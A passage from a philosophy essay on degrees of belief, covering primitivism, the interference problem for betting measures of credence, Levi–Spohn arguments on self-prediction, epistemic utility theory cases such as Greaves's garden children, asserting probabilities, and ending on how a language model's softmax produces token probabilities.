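Eriksson and Hájek concluded, more radically, that philosophers should stop trying to define "degree of belief" in other terms and should treat it as a primitive concept of the best theory of rational belief and decision. A theory can still be informative about credences without defining them, just as David Hilbert's axioms for geometry are informative about points. The axioms do not define "point" or "line", but they relate the two, for example by requiring that exactly one line passes through any two points.

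According to the corresponding principles for credence, a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability, respond to evidence, match the chances she knows about, and determine how much weight she gives each possible outcome when she makes a decision. Only the last principle is about choice. Williamson describes a version of Lottie's case in which her credence is not defined by how she would bet. She has it because she has adjusted her confidence to the chances. He also mentions a juror who raises her probability that the defendant is guilty as strong evidence comes in, but puts off any outright belief until she has heard the closing arguments. We understand the juror's state of mind without asking how she would bet on the verdict.

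Credences also have effects that are not choices. In an example from Rabinowicz and Eriksson, someone who is confident of passing a driving test stays calm and drives well, while a nervous candidate drives badly. Both may have the same preferences and make the same decisions at every junction. If we defined credence only by its role in choosing, these effects would be incidental to it, but a primitivist can treat them as further evidence of someone's credences.

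The main worry about primitivism, which treats credence as a basic concept and declines to define it, is that it seems to provide no test for which things have credences. We need some way to decide whether a chess program or a dog has them, and to explain why a thermostat does not. A betting account supplies a test, even if it is a bad one.

Eriksson and Hájek answer that the theory supplies the content a definition would have supplied. On this approach, we should find out whether a dog has credences by asking whether the theory helps us understand the dog. If the dog has states that strengthen and weaken with the evidence and combine with its wants to guide what it does, we have good reason to ascribe credences to it. The thermostat's metal strip bends with the temperature, but we can explain everything it does without mentioning degrees of confidence.

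This is a reasonable answer, but it makes primitivism hard to distinguish from functionalism. If having states that fit the theory is enough for having credences, we can define a credence as a state that fits the theory, and the concept is not basic. If it isn't enough, a creature could fit the theory perfectly and have no credences, and primitivists have not said what it would lack. Eriksson herself later moved towards a definition. In 2014 she and Rabinowicz suggested that beliefs can be defined by their double role of tracking the truth and guiding behaviour, though they thought the idea needed much more work.

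Elliott raises a related difficulty about numbers. He thinks that whatever makes someone's credence 0.6 rather than 0.5 should also explain why 0.6 is the stronger credence. Preferences can explain this, because she values a bet closer to the value of its prize as she becomes more confident of winning. It is less clear how a primitivist could explain it.

A primitivist could borrow de Finetti's comparison with a lottery. If the monk is exactly as confident that he is looking at Everest as he is that a ticket drawn at random from ten, nine of them winners, will win, we can assign 0.9 to his confidence. He can make the comparison without wanting to win anything. This works only if his credence that the ticket will win is 0.9, as the theory of rational belief requires of someone who knows the chances. The numbers would then come from principles about evidence, and people who respond irrationally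 to known chances might have no exact credences.

### What a stated probability is evidence of

If a credence is an inner state, someone who states a probability is giving evidence about that state, and the evidence can be good or bad. A religious believer can sincerely say that she is 95 per cent sure that gamblers go to hell. Her statement may be accurate, and because she will never bet on it, it may be the best evidence anyone has of how confident she is.

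A sincere statement of credence can also be mistaken. Suppose the nervous candidate says, and believes, that she is 95 per cent sure of passing her driving test, but her hands are shaking, she has already booked a second test, and she has told her family not to plan a celebration. Her credence is probably much lower than 95 per cent. She has misjudged her own confidence rather than lied. The gambler who told her rivals "50 per cent" did lie, because she knew her credence was 0.8.

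In all three cases, there is a fact about how confident the person is, and the number she gives does not create it. This is true on both Elliott's account and primitivism. Silence also does not show that someone has no credence. People state probabilities for reasons, and the monk, who wants nothing, has no reason to answer if we ask how sure he is that the mountain is Everest.

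## When the offer of a bet changes the belief it should measure

Someone with no scruples about gambling, no taste for risk and no wish to mislead anyone can still have a credence that differs from her betting rate. Ramsey gave one reason in 1926, when he wrote that the proposal of a bet "may inevitably alter" a person's opinion. He compared it to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge and observing the force on it. The new charge can rearrange the charges already there, so the experimenter measures a different field.

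In *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013) developed this into a general argument against identifying credences with betting rates. They argue that when Ann decides whether to bet on a proposition, she should consider how likely it would be to hold if she made the bet, given that she has the opportunity to make it, rather than rely on her present credence in it.

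### A bet on an exam

Suppose Ann's credence that she will pass an exam next month is 0.6. A bookmaker who may have seen her practice papers could offer to sell her a bet that pays £100 if she passes. She thinks such an offer is unlikely, but that its probability is 0.09 if she is going to fail and only 0.04 if she is going to pass. Her credence in passing, given the offer, is therefore

(0.6 × 0.04)/(0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.09) = 0.024/0.06 = 0.4.

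But with £100 at stake she would study harder, and she thinks this would raise her chance of passing from 0.4 to 0.5. If we ignore the effort of studying and any other value a pass has for her, she would pay at most £50 for the bet, so her betting rate, at least as a buyer, is 0.5. At a price of £55, someone who relied on a credence of 0.6 would expect to gain 0.6 × £45 − 0.4 × £55 = £5, but Ann expects to lose £5, so she refuses.

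She has all three credences now, before any bookmaker has approached her:

| What Ann's credence is about | What she supposes | Her credence |
|---|---|---|
| She will pass | Nothing | 0.6 |
| She will pass, studying as usual | The bookmaker offers the bet | 0.4 |
| She would pass if she took the bet | The bookmaker offers the bet | 0.5 |

Her present disposition to bet depends on the last of these. Rabinowicz and Eriksson express the general rule roughly as follows. A bet on A is acceptable to an agent if its price, divided by the prize, is no greater than

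P(A would be true if she bet on it | she has the opportunity to bet on it).

The part after the bar accounts for what she would learn from having the opportunity, and "would be true if she bet on it" accounts for the effects of betting. If she would learn nothing relevant and the bet would not affect A, the expression reduces to P(A), as when Ann bets on rain with a friend who has read the same forecast. In the exam case, the two effects could cancel out. If studying raised her chance of passing to 0.6, she would pay £60, and her betting rate would match her credence by coincidence.

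Ann may not have a single betting rate. Suppose the bookmaker wants to buy the bet from her. She might infer that she had done well in the practice exam, and her credence in passing might rise to 0.8. But selling the bet would mean owing £100 if she passed, so she might then study less, reducing her chance of passing to 0.7. She would therefore buy at £50 or less and sell at £70 or more, and there is no price at which she would do both. People who hate losing money have a similar gap between their prices, but that doesn't explain Ann's gap, because she values every pound equally.

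### What an offer reveals and what a bet causes

The bookmaker's offer is evidence about the exam because he may know something Ann does not. An offer to bet on almost any other proposition could be evidence in the same way. If Ann offers the bet herself and a stranger eagerly accepts, she has reason to worry that the stranger knows something she does not.

Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb argued in 2006 that cases like this are harmless, because once Ann has heard the offer, she has a new credence and bets in line with it. They thought that in a better counterexample, the offer would leave her credence unchanged. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin and offer Ann a bet on heads. She knows that if the coin is going to land heads, someone will swap the money in the bet for forgeries. Her credence in heads stays at 1/2, but she won't pay anything for the bet, since she would win fake money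 if the coin lands heads and lose real money if it lands tails.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that the simpler cases are troublesome enough. The betting interpretation is supposed to cover the credence Ann had before the offer, and an experimenter who offers her a bet is trying to discover that same credence. Their reply seems right. An experimenter who records Ann's price after the offer learns something about her, but not that her credence was 0.6.

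Bets can also affect the outcome. If someone who is confident of falling asleep tonight bets that she will, trying to win may keep her awake. A bet on being happy next week could make her miserable with worry, or happier because she looks forward to winning. And if she bets that she will *not* fall asleep, she can deliberately stay awake to win.

In more disputed cases, people learn something from their own decision to bet. Suppose a woman is confident that she is not a gambler, and a friend offers her a bet on it. Accepting would be some evidence that she is a gambler, though a single bet would not turn her into one. Evidential decision theorists evaluate an act by how likely its outcomes are given that the agent performs it, so they would tell her to take this evidence into account. Causal decision theorists consider only what the act would bring about, so they would tell her to rely on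 her original confidence.

For this reason, Rabinowicz and Eriksson do not rest their argument on such cases. Ann's exam is a problem on either theory, because she already has the evidence from the offer when she decides, and her extra study would be an effect of the bet.

### Bets on one's own choices

The causal effect is greatest when people bet on something they can simply decide to do. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi have used such bets to argue that an agent who is deliberating has, or should have, no credences about which option she will choose.

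Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs Spohn's argument from 1977. Suppose Ann is choosing between red and white wine, and white is worth 4 more to her than red. Someone offers her one of these bets, with everything measured in units of utility:

- A bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if she orders red. By accepting it and ordering red, she gains 5 and gives up 4, so she should accept.
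- A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 if she orders red. By accepting it and ordering red, she gains 2 and gives up 4, so she should refuse.

The price is two-thirds of the prize in both cases, but whether Ann should accept depends on how much she would gain. No ratio of price to prize separates the bets she would take from the ones she would refuse, so she has no betting rate for ordering red. If credences are betting rates, she has no credence in it either.

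Levi's argument concerns the option Ann prefers. Suppose someone offers her a bet that pays £1 if she orders white. She should be willing to pay any price up to £1, because she can accept the bet and then order white, which she wanted anyway. Her betting rate for white is therefore 1. If this is also her credence, she is certain that she will order white.

Levi thinks this certainty would undermine her deliberation, because an option is open to an agent only if she regards it as a serious possibility that she will choose it. If Ann were certain that she would order white, red would not be an option for her. The same reasoning would apply to every choice, so the only options open to a rational agent would be the ones she ought to choose, and principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. To avoid this, Levi denies that an agent should have credences about which option she will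 choose while deliberating.

Rabinowicz objects that Ann may be willing to accept the bet *and* order white without being willing to accept the bet by itself. If she pays £1 for it, she cannot win anything, and she will lose £1 if she ends up ordering red. He compares her to a driver who is stuck behind a slow vehicle and is willing to change lanes and accelerate. If the driver has any doubt that he will change lanes, he should not be willing to accelerate.

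Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that this doubt does not arise. If one of Ann's options is to accept the bet and order white, she can be sure that she will do both if she chooses that option. If she considers the bet by itself, she is in a different situation, where she is predicting what she will do and no longer deciding.

Even if Levi is right about this, a betting rate of 1 shows only that Ann can make sure she wins. It doesn't measure how confident she was of ordering white before anyone offered her a bet. Rabinowicz accepts that agents have no betting rates for the options they are deliberating about, and concludes that credences are not always betting rates. He adds that Spohn's argument, once modified so that Ann need not be certain of carrying out her plan, would also rule out credences about her future choices. A large enough prize could change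 what she orders next Tuesday too, yet Levi himself allows people to predict their future choices.

Levi has since made clear that his argument is conditional on equating credences with betting rates. His complaint about Ann having a credence of 0.7 in ordering white is that it would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in her deliberation, not that it would be incoherent. Spohn agrees that it would have no role. To decide between the wines, Ann needs to know how much she would like each one, not how likely she is to order it.

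Rabinowicz replies that these credences can be useful. If Ann thinks she is very unlikely to choose an option that looks unattractive, she can spend less time considering it. They can also explain why some decisions are unstable. In a well-known story, a man trying to avoid Death can travel to either of two cities, but Death is good at predicting which one he will choose. The more the man leans toward one city, the more confident he becomes that Death is waiting there, so he starts to prefer the other.

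Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, describes someone choosing between jobs at two universities. While she is still deliberating, one of them raises its offer by $10,000. She would naturally become more confident that she will accept that job, but on Levi's view she should have no credence about her choice while she deliberates. Her credences about her choice would also have to vanish when she began to deliberate and return when she finished, though she had learned nothing that undermined them.

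The gaps would spread to other subjects. If Hájek believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he could not have a credence that she will worry while he is deciding whether to go. He also denies that a rational agent must be certain of choosing rationally, since the agent may have good reason to doubt herself or may not yet have worked out which option is best.

Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, also thinks Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief, and argues that people need beliefs about their own decisions to act deliberately. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a core of the Levi–Spohn thesis but trace some of the disagreement to different uses of words such as "credence". Levi and Spohn have a strong case if a credence is by definition a number that sets an agent's betting rates. But if it is her degree of confidence, Hájek's examples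 are more convincing, and the betting arguments do not refute them.

### Attempts to remove the interference

One fix is to have a random device make the offers. Ann would then learn nothing about her exam from an offer, if she trusted the device, but she would still study harder if she accepted. If studying adds 0.1 to her chance of passing, as before, she would now pay £70.

Another is a sealed bet, which Ann will forget as soon as she accepts it and which nobody will mention until after the exam. It cannot affect how hard she studies. But if it comes from the informed bookmaker, his offer still lowers her credence to 0.4 before she decides, so she would pay only £40. Forgetting doesn't help with bets on a present choice either. As Rabinowicz points out, if Ann has to accept the bet and choose her wine at the same moment, she has no time to forget.

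Sebastian Enqvist suggested to Rabinowicz and Eriksson that we imagine an exact double of the agent in another possible world, betting on what happens in ours, where her bets cannot affect anything. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that the opportunity to bet could still give her evidence.

| Kind of bet | Does the offer still provide evidence? | Does the bet still affect the outcome? | Most Ann would pay |
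|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bet with the informed bookmaker | Yes | Yes | £50 |
| Bet offered by a random device | No | Yes | £70 |
| Informed bookmaker's bet that she will forget | Yes | No | £40 |
| Randomly offered bet that she will forget | No | No | £60 |

Combining the two repairs gives the right price, but few real bets work this way. Rabinowicz considers a different arrangement for choices like Ann's wine. Ann commits to a price for a unit bet on her ordering white. Because she has no idea whether she will have to buy or sell at that price, the commitment gives her no reason to order either wine. Like de Finetti's banker, an agent cautious enough to judge a commitment by its worse side will accept only a price equal to her credence.

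This works only if Ann has no opinion at all about which side she will be on, which Rabinowicz admits is rare. In his later work with Eriksson, he notes that a bookmaker who proposes such a deal may have private information, which would be a reason to refuse it. Tossing a coin to decide her side would remove that worry, but she would then expect to break even at any price, as the banker does when both sides are equally likely.

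De Finetti's penalties involve no bookmaker whose offer could give Ann evidence, but she can still influence her exam result. If she states x as her probability of passing, her penalty is x² if she fails and (1 − x)² if she passes, so passing lowers it by 2x − 1. If she states 0.9, her penalty is 0.8 lower if she passes, but if she states 0.2, it is 0.6 lower if she fails.

The proof that she does best by stating her actual credence assumes that nothing she says or does will change the probability of the event. If she states 0.6 and studies as usual, her expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If she states 0 and stays in bed on the day of the exam, her penalty is 0. Penalties therefore solve the problem well for forecasts of rain, but not for events the forecaster can control.

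A defender of the betting interpretation could say that Ann is disposed to pay £60, but would lose the disposition as soon as anyone offered her the bet. Philosophers call such dispositions finkish. In an example from C. B. Martin, a wire is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it, but a circuit breaker would cut in at the first touch. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this reply attractive, but they doubt that a disposition exists if something like the circuit breaker usually interferes with it. Also, no one could observe Ann's disposition by offering her the bet, because the offer would remove it.

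An experimenter could ask Ann what she would pay without offering her a bet. The question might leave her opinion and study habits unchanged. But if she truthfully says what she would pay the informed bookmaker, her answer will still be £50, because she can foresee both the evidence and the extra work. To get an answer of £60, the experimenter would have to tell her to ignore both, which amounts to asking for her present credence.

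Even a direct question can change Ann's opinion. If her tutor asks how likely she thinks she is to pass, she may wonder why he is asking, and her credence may fall from 0.6 to 0.5. When she answers "50 per cent", she is sincere, rational and right about her own state of mind, but the tutor has not learned how confident she was before he asked. Asking the question and offering the bet on separate occasions, or in separate sessions with a language model, would stop one from influencing the other, but each could still change the belief it is meant to measure. The tutor could ask how confident Ann was before he spoke, and if she remembers, she can tell him 60 per cent.

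## Whether holding, adopting or stating a credence is an act

When Ann's tutor asked how likely she was to pass, her credence fell from 0.6 to 0.5, and she told him "50 per cent". Telling him was plainly an act. It is less clear whether the fall in her confidence was an act, or whether being 50 per cent confident is one.

An act here is something an agent does at a particular time and can do for a purpose, as when Ann buys a ticket to win money. Blushing also happens at a particular time, but people don't blush for a purpose, so it isn't an act.

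### Holding a credence

Ann is 50 per cent confident of passing even while she cooks dinner or sleeps. Her confidence is not an act on any of the main accounts of credence. Ramsey identified a degree of belief with a readiness to act, and a person can be ready to act without acting. For Lewis, Ann's credences depend on her whole pattern of dispositions, most of which she is not exercising at any moment. Primitivists think a credence is an inner state, and the Zen monk could be in such a state all his life without acting on it.

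The operationalist reading of de Finetti defines a person's probability by the price she names, but even on this reading only naming the price is an act. If her probability is instead the price she would name, having it is a disposition.

Credences do show in acts. Because Ann is unsure of passing, she does another practice paper and puts off booking a holiday.

Reasons for holding a credence also differ from reasons for acting. If the tutor asks Ann why she is doing another practice paper, she can say she wants to pass. If he asks why she is only 50 per cent confident of passing, he is asking for evidence, such as her last mark. She might say that low expectations will spare her disappointment, which could explain her low confidence but is not evidence that she will fail.

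We can still criticise people for their credences without supposing that they chose them. When we call someone overconfident, we mean only that he is more confident than his evidence supports.

### Whether anyone can believe at will

The fall in Ann's confidence happened at a particular moment, so it is a better candidate for an act than the confidence itself. If it was an act, she should be able to do the same thing for a purpose, such as winning a prize. In *Deciding to believe*, Williams (1973) argued that nobody can acquire a belief in this way. People just happen to be unable to blush at will, but he thought the very idea of belief rules out believing at will.

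Suppose someone offers Ann £1,000 to believe that the number of stars in the galaxy is even. Applied to her, Williams's argument goes roughly like this:

1. To believe something is to take it to be true.
2. If Ann could acquire this belief at will, she could acquire it whether or not it was true, and she would know that she could.
3. If she remembered afterwards that she had acquired it for the money, regardless of its truth, she could not regard it as a belief of hers.
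4. If she always forgot, she could never know that she had this power. But people who can do something at will must know that they can do it.

The usual reply is that the origin of a belief can differ from what supports it now. Suppose Ann makes herself believe on Monday, for money, that she will pass her exam. By Friday she has done well in three practice papers. She can now think, without strain, "I acquired this belief for money, but I have good evidence that it's true." The fourth step is also doubtful, because Ann might learn from a friend's records that she has used her power to make herself believe things a dozen times, even if she can't remember any of the beliefs she acquired that way.

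The reply seems to defeat Williams's claim that believing at will is impossible by definition. It does not help Ann with the stars, because she knows she has no evidence about them. As long as she is aware of that, it is hard to see how she could settle on "even" just because she would be paid for it.

Williams was writing about outright belief, but a similar difficulty arises for credences. Suppose Ann's evidence supports a credence of 0.7 in rain, and she tries to raise her credence to 0.9 for a reward. If she remembers what her evidence supports, she will think 0.9 is too high, and so she will not be 90 per cent confident of rain.

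People can do things that change their credences. Ann can open the curtains to find out whether it is raining. Opening them is an act, and she does it to form a more accurate opinion, but she cannot choose whether she will become more or less confident of rain. She could also hire a hypnotist to make her more confident. She would then be choosing the result, but she would bring it about by an ordinary act, much as she could make herself blush by reading her old diaries aloud.

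### Scoring credences as if they were options

Some philosophers nevertheless evaluate credences with the methods that decision theorists use for choices. In epistemic utility theory, the value of a credence is its accuracy, or how close it is to the truth. A credence of 0.9 in rain is more accurate than one of 0.7 if it rains, and less accurate if it doesn't. The theory's defenders hope to justify rules of rational belief by showing that following them is a good way to have accurate credences.

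De Finetti's quadratic penalty can measure how inaccurate credences are. In 1998 James Joyce used a result like de Finetti's about incoherent forecasts to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. His argument applies to Ann even if she isn't making a forecast for anyone or risking any money. If her credences in rain and no rain add up to more than 1, other credences would be closer to the truth whether or not it rains.

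Carr explains in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* that treating credences as options need not imply that people choose them. Theorists speak of epistemic "acts" to bring out the analogy with decision theory, and they can use the theory to evaluate people's credences from the outside without advising anyone to choose them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* likewise treats epistemic norms as primarily about states, though it says they also govern activities such as gathering evidence.

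The analogy causes no trouble when Ann forecasts rain, because her credence has no effect on the weather. Hilary Greaves showed in 2013 what can happen when a credence affects the facts, and Konek and Levinstein discuss her best-known case in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*. Emily is walking through a garden where a child is playing in plain view. Ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse, and each may come out to play in a minute. If q is Emily's credence that the first child is in the garden, each of the ten will come out with chance 1 − q/2.

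Suppose that Emily knows all this and matches her credence about each of the ten to its chance of coming out. Since the first child is there, her penalty for that proposition is (1 − q)². When someone's credence equals the chance, her expected penalty is the chance multiplied by one minus the chance, which for each of the ten is (1 − q/2)(q/2). Her total expected penalty is therefore

(1 − q)² + 10(1 − q/2)(q/2) = 1 + 3q − 1.5q².

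| Emily's credence in the first child | Chance that each of the others comes out | Expected penalty for the first child | Expected penalty for the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If Emily believes that the first child is there, as she can see, the best she can do is have a credence of 1/2 for each of the other ten children, and her penalty is 2.5. If she is certain that the first child is not there, she is completely wrong about that child but completely right about the other ten, so her penalty is only 1. If adopting a credence is an act, and Emily cares only about accuracy, she should make herself certain that the child she sees is not there.

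With only three children in the summerhouse, Emily would have no incentive to deny what she sees, because her total inaccuracy would be 1 if she did and 0.75 if she didn't. But as Konek and Levinstein point out, for any measure of accuracy someone can devise a case in which taking a bribe of this kind improves overall accuracy.

Greaves felt torn about the case. Emily has conclusive evidence that the first child is there, so it seems she should believe it, but she would be more accurate overall if she could persuade herself to ignore the evidence. If she did, most people would probably say she had made a clever trade but was no longer believing rationally.

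### Carr's dilemma

In Carr's simpler case, your perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. If your credence is y, your expected penalty is y(1 − y). This is 0.25 if your credence is 0.5, and 0 if you are certain either way.

Suppose that before you spoke to the teacher, your credence in success, on the supposition that her claim was true, was 1/2. Conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence, requires you to have a credence of 1/2 in success once you learn that her claim is true. But if adopting a credence is an act that aims at accuracy, you should be certain of success or certain of failure, and it doesn't matter which.

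Carr gives three reasons to think that a credence of 1/2 is reasonable here. You may have good evidence, perhaps from your past behaviour, that you tend to stay undecided in such situations. The teacher's information favours neither success nor failure. And it would be strange if the same evidence supported complete confidence in success and complete confidence in failure, but nothing in between.

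Cases like these leave epistemic utility theorists with a dilemma. They can evaluate a credence by how accurate it would be if you had it, which Carr calls a *consequentialist* rule. This rule fits the idea that rational belief aims at truth, but it conflicts with conditionalization and sometimes even with the laws of probability. In a variant of the case, you will do the handstand if and only if your credence that you will do it is at most 1/2. If your credences are 1/2 for success and 0 for failure, you will succeed, and your total penalty will be 0.25. The lowest possible penalty with credences that add up to 1 is 0.5. Michael Caie concluded from cases like this that incoherent credences can be rational.

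The alternative is to calculate expected penalties using only your present credences, ignoring the effects of adopting a new one. With credence 1/2 in success, you would expect a penalty of 0.5 for being certain of success and 0.25 for remaining undecided, so you should keep your credence of 1/2. Carr calls this a *nonconsequentialist* rule. Epistemic utility theorists had been using it to defend conditionalization, often without noticing how it differs from ordinary decision theory.

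Carr objects that 0.5 cannot be the expected penalty of anything you might come to believe. You know that if you were certain of success, you would succeed and your penalty would be 0. The figure is higher because the calculation includes a case where you are certain of success but fail, which the teacher has told you cannot happen. In Carr's view, the rule evaluates credences only as lists of numbers, which we can compare with the facts whether or not anyone has those levels of confidence. It is not obvious why someone who wants accurate beliefs should care about that comparison.

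Carr still prefers the nonconsequentialist rules, because their verdicts are more plausible. But she concludes that rationality does not require people to aim at true belief, and that epistemic utility theorists need some other justification for these rules before using them to defend anything else.

### Fit to the world and effects on the world

Konek and Levinstein think both calculations are legitimate because they evaluate different things. They explain the difference with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If he buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective writes down the margarine as butter, the mistake is in her record. Acts, like the man's purchases, are good to the extent that they make the world match what the agent wants, whereas beliefs,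 like the detective's record, are good to the extent that they match the world.

A belief can also have effects, but they don't make it a good belief. Konek and Levinstein imagine that God believes there is light when there is none, and that this belief causes light to appear. The belief is inaccurate until the light appears. From then on it is valuable because it is true, and having caused the light adds nothing to that value.

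Suppose that Emily believes what she sees, so that each of the other children has an even chance of coming out. She can evaluate two sets of credences in two ways:

| Credences | Expected penalty if she adopted them | Expected penalty given the chances as they are |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that the first child is there, 1/2 for each of the others | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Certain that the first child is not there, certain that the others will come out | 1 | 6 |

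The first column of figures is for the act of adopting the credences, and the second measures how well they fit the world. The bribe improves her accuracy only because it changes what the other children do. If each of them has an even chance of coming out, being certain that all ten will come out gives her an inaccuracy of 5 on average, and denying that the first child is there adds 1.

Suppose that Emily took the bribe. All the other children will come out, so her penalty is 1, but a credence of 1 in all eleven children would fit the facts perfectly. Adopting those credences would make the other children less likely to come out, which gives her a reason not to change her mind. But it doesn't make her present credences fit the facts better.

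For Konek and Levinstein, an agent is epistemically irrational if she prefers some other set of credences to her own or if, given her evidence, she ought to. Emily is therefore epistemically irrational if she takes the bribe, even though taking it is the best act for someone who cares only about accuracy. They treat the judgment about which act is best as practical. Building the Large Hadron Collider or reading your sister's diary could also make your beliefs more accurate, but you aren't epistemically irrational if you do neither.

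The words "given her evidence" are essential because if Emily really were certain that the first child is absent, she would expect a penalty of 0 by her own credences. To show that she ought to prefer other credences, Konek and Levinstein add a principle that she should defer to the chances she knows. They concede that the principle is not fully general, because someone could devise a case in which she is rewarded for being wrong about the chances themselves. Their verdict therefore seems to rest on respect for the evidence as well as on accuracy.

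They also answer the objection that rules of belief would no longer be a means to accuracy. You could guarantee that your partner wants her birthday present by giving her socks and a pill that makes her want socks. Choosing something she already wants is a better way to pick a present, though less certain to work. Similarly, they think rational credences are a good way to be accurate by fitting the world, even if someone can sometimes be more accurate by changing the world to fit her credences.

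This answers part of Carr's complaint well. We can compare credences with the facts without asking what would happen if someone adopted them, just as we can say that an old map fits a town better than a new one without asking what would happen if the council adopted the old one. But Konek and Levinstein have also given up the simple idea that rational believers get as close to the truth as they can, which is much of what Carr said they would have to give up.

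Konek and Levinstein do not rescue conditionalization in the handstand case either. They discuss a man about to leap across a chasm, whose chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. They conclude that any credence is rational for him because it will match the chance. That would allow someone whose credence was 1/2 to become certain of success for no reason, which conditionalization forbids. In another of their cases, Alice's insecure boss will promote her if and only if her credence that he will is below 1/2. Whatever her credence is, she ought to prefer a different one. Konek and Levinstein accept that she can't be rational, and blame her circumstances.

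Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, makes a related distinction between plans and dispositions. In her example, you learn that she is buying a salamander, which may be red or spotted. If you are confident that it will be one or the other, she will buy the one you expect, and if you are neutral, she will toss a coin. A plan to believe that it is red would guarantee that you are right, and Horowitz thinks we naturally judge plans by the results of carrying them out. Yet the rational response seems to be a credence of 1/2 in each possibility. She concludes that conditionalization is a bad plan, although being disposed to conditionalize is good.

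We should expect this if credences are dispositions or inner states. If we judged them by their effects, as we judge acts, we would praise Emily for denying what she can see.

### Asserting a probability

Ann's "50 per cent" was an assertion, which means that she put something forward as true. People assert things at particular times and for all sorts of purposes, so asserting is clearly an act. (Whether a language model's text counts as assertion is a separate question.)

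Assertions are subject to at least two norms. A speaker should be sincere, asserting only what she believes, and she should have warrant, or good enough grounds for what she says. Philosophers disagree about how good the grounds must be. Timothy Williamson has argued that people should assert only what they know. On that view, Lottie should not say before the draw that her ticket will lose, but she may say that it will almost certainly lose.

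The sincerity norm doesn't apply to credences themselves, because it makes no sense to say that someone holds a credence insincerely. When the gambler, whose credence was 0.8, told her rivals that it was 0.5, only her statement was insincere.

A person can convey her credence by describing it or by expressing it. If Ann says "I am 70 per cent sure that it will rain", she describes her own state of mind. If she says "It will probably rain", she expresses her confidence but is talking about the weather. A friend who answers "No, it won't" disagrees with the second statement. To contradict the first, he would have to claim that Ann is wrong about how sure she is.

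The two statements also need different grounds. Suppose Ann's garden is dry, and wishful thinking makes her 70 per cent confident of rain, although the only forecast she has seen puts the chance at 20 per cent. She is justified in saying "I am 70 per cent sure", which is true, because she knows how confident she is. She would be just as sincere in saying "It will probably rain", but she would not be justified.

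Describing one's confidence in ordinary English may be less straightforward than this. Goodman argues in *Degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities* that questions about how confident someone is are not always questions about her credence. For example, Carl, a coach, thinks that Petra will win a race against Quinn and Rita. It makes sense to ask how likely he thinks it is that Quinn will win, but it sounds odd to ask how confident he is that she will, since he doesn't think she will.

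Another of Goodman's examples is Juan, who thinks it 90 per cent likely that he weighs at least 75 kg and 90 per cent likely that he weighs at most 77 kg. The probability that his weight is within those limits is then 80 per cent. If being confident just meant having a credence of, say, 85 per cent or more, Juan could be confident of each limit but not that his weight is between them. Most people find that description contradictory. Goodman acknowledges that some readers, especially those used to thinking in probabilities, will not share these reactions.

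Goodman also observes that when someone answers a question, listeners do not distinguish her confidence in her answer from how likely she thinks it is to be true. If a friend asks whether it will rain and Ann says "Yes, I'm 70 per cent sure", he can take 0.7 to be her credence. "I'm 20 per cent sure that it will rain" sounds stranger, and "I think there's a 20 per cent chance" would be clearer.

A statement can also describe the speaker and soften a claim at the same time. Someone who gives Novak Djokovic a 25 per cent chance of winning Wimbledon may say "I'm not sure, but I think Djokovic will win", as long as she thinks nobody else is more likely to. Some philosophers say that "I think" here softens a claim about the tennis, and doubt that it literally describes the speaker. Goodman replies that others can correctly report that she thinks Djokovic will win. He believes the words do describe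 her, and that this explains why they soften the claim.

Naming a number can also be an offer. When de Finetti's banker names 0.7 for rain, she commits herself to buying and selling tickets that pay £1 if it rains, at 70p each. That price can be unwise, but it isn't true or false, so offering it can't be a lie. If Ann tells a friend that she is 70 per cent sure of rain, she makes a claim that may be false, and may be a lie, but she doesn't promise to sell him a ticket at that price.

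### What a bribe can buy

Stating a credence is an act in the ordinary sense, since Ann chooses what to say. An employer's bonus gave her a reason to forecast 0.9 for rain while her credence stayed at 0.7. An eccentric could likewise get her to say "It will almost certainly rain" by offering her £100. She would be insincere even if a new forecast that she hasn't seen made rain almost certain, because her credence would still be 0.7.

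Now suppose he has a device that reads credences, and will pay Ann only if hers is 0.9 at noon. Saying "90 per cent" will not earn her the money. She also cannot earn it by deciding to be more confident, because his offer is no evidence of rain. She could spend the morning with people who always expect bad weather, or go to the hypnotist. Those would be acts, and if her credence rose to 0.9, the rise would be one of their effects. Adopting a credence is an act only in the sense that warming up by lighting a fire is an act, because in both cases the person does something else that causes the change.

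If she had already seen a forecast that made her 90 per cent confident, she would not have to do anything for the device to give the right reading at noon. She could even be asleep, because holding a credence is not an act.

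## What each view says about a language model's output probabilities

We need to know how a language model produces its probabilities to tell whether they are more like Ann's credence or her statement of it.

### From scores to sampled words

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, the network computes a score for every token that could come next. A formula called softmax then converts the scores, which can be positive or negative, into probabilities:

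probability of token k = e^(xₖ/T) ÷ (e^(x₁/T) + e^(x₂/T) + …)

Here xₖ is the score of token k, and T is the temperature, which the user or operator sets. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the scores are.

Suppose the text so far is "The coin landed on", and only two tokens have scores high enough to matter. The token "heads" has a score of 2, and "tails" has a score of 1.

| Temperature | Probability of "heads" | Probability of "tails" |
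|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
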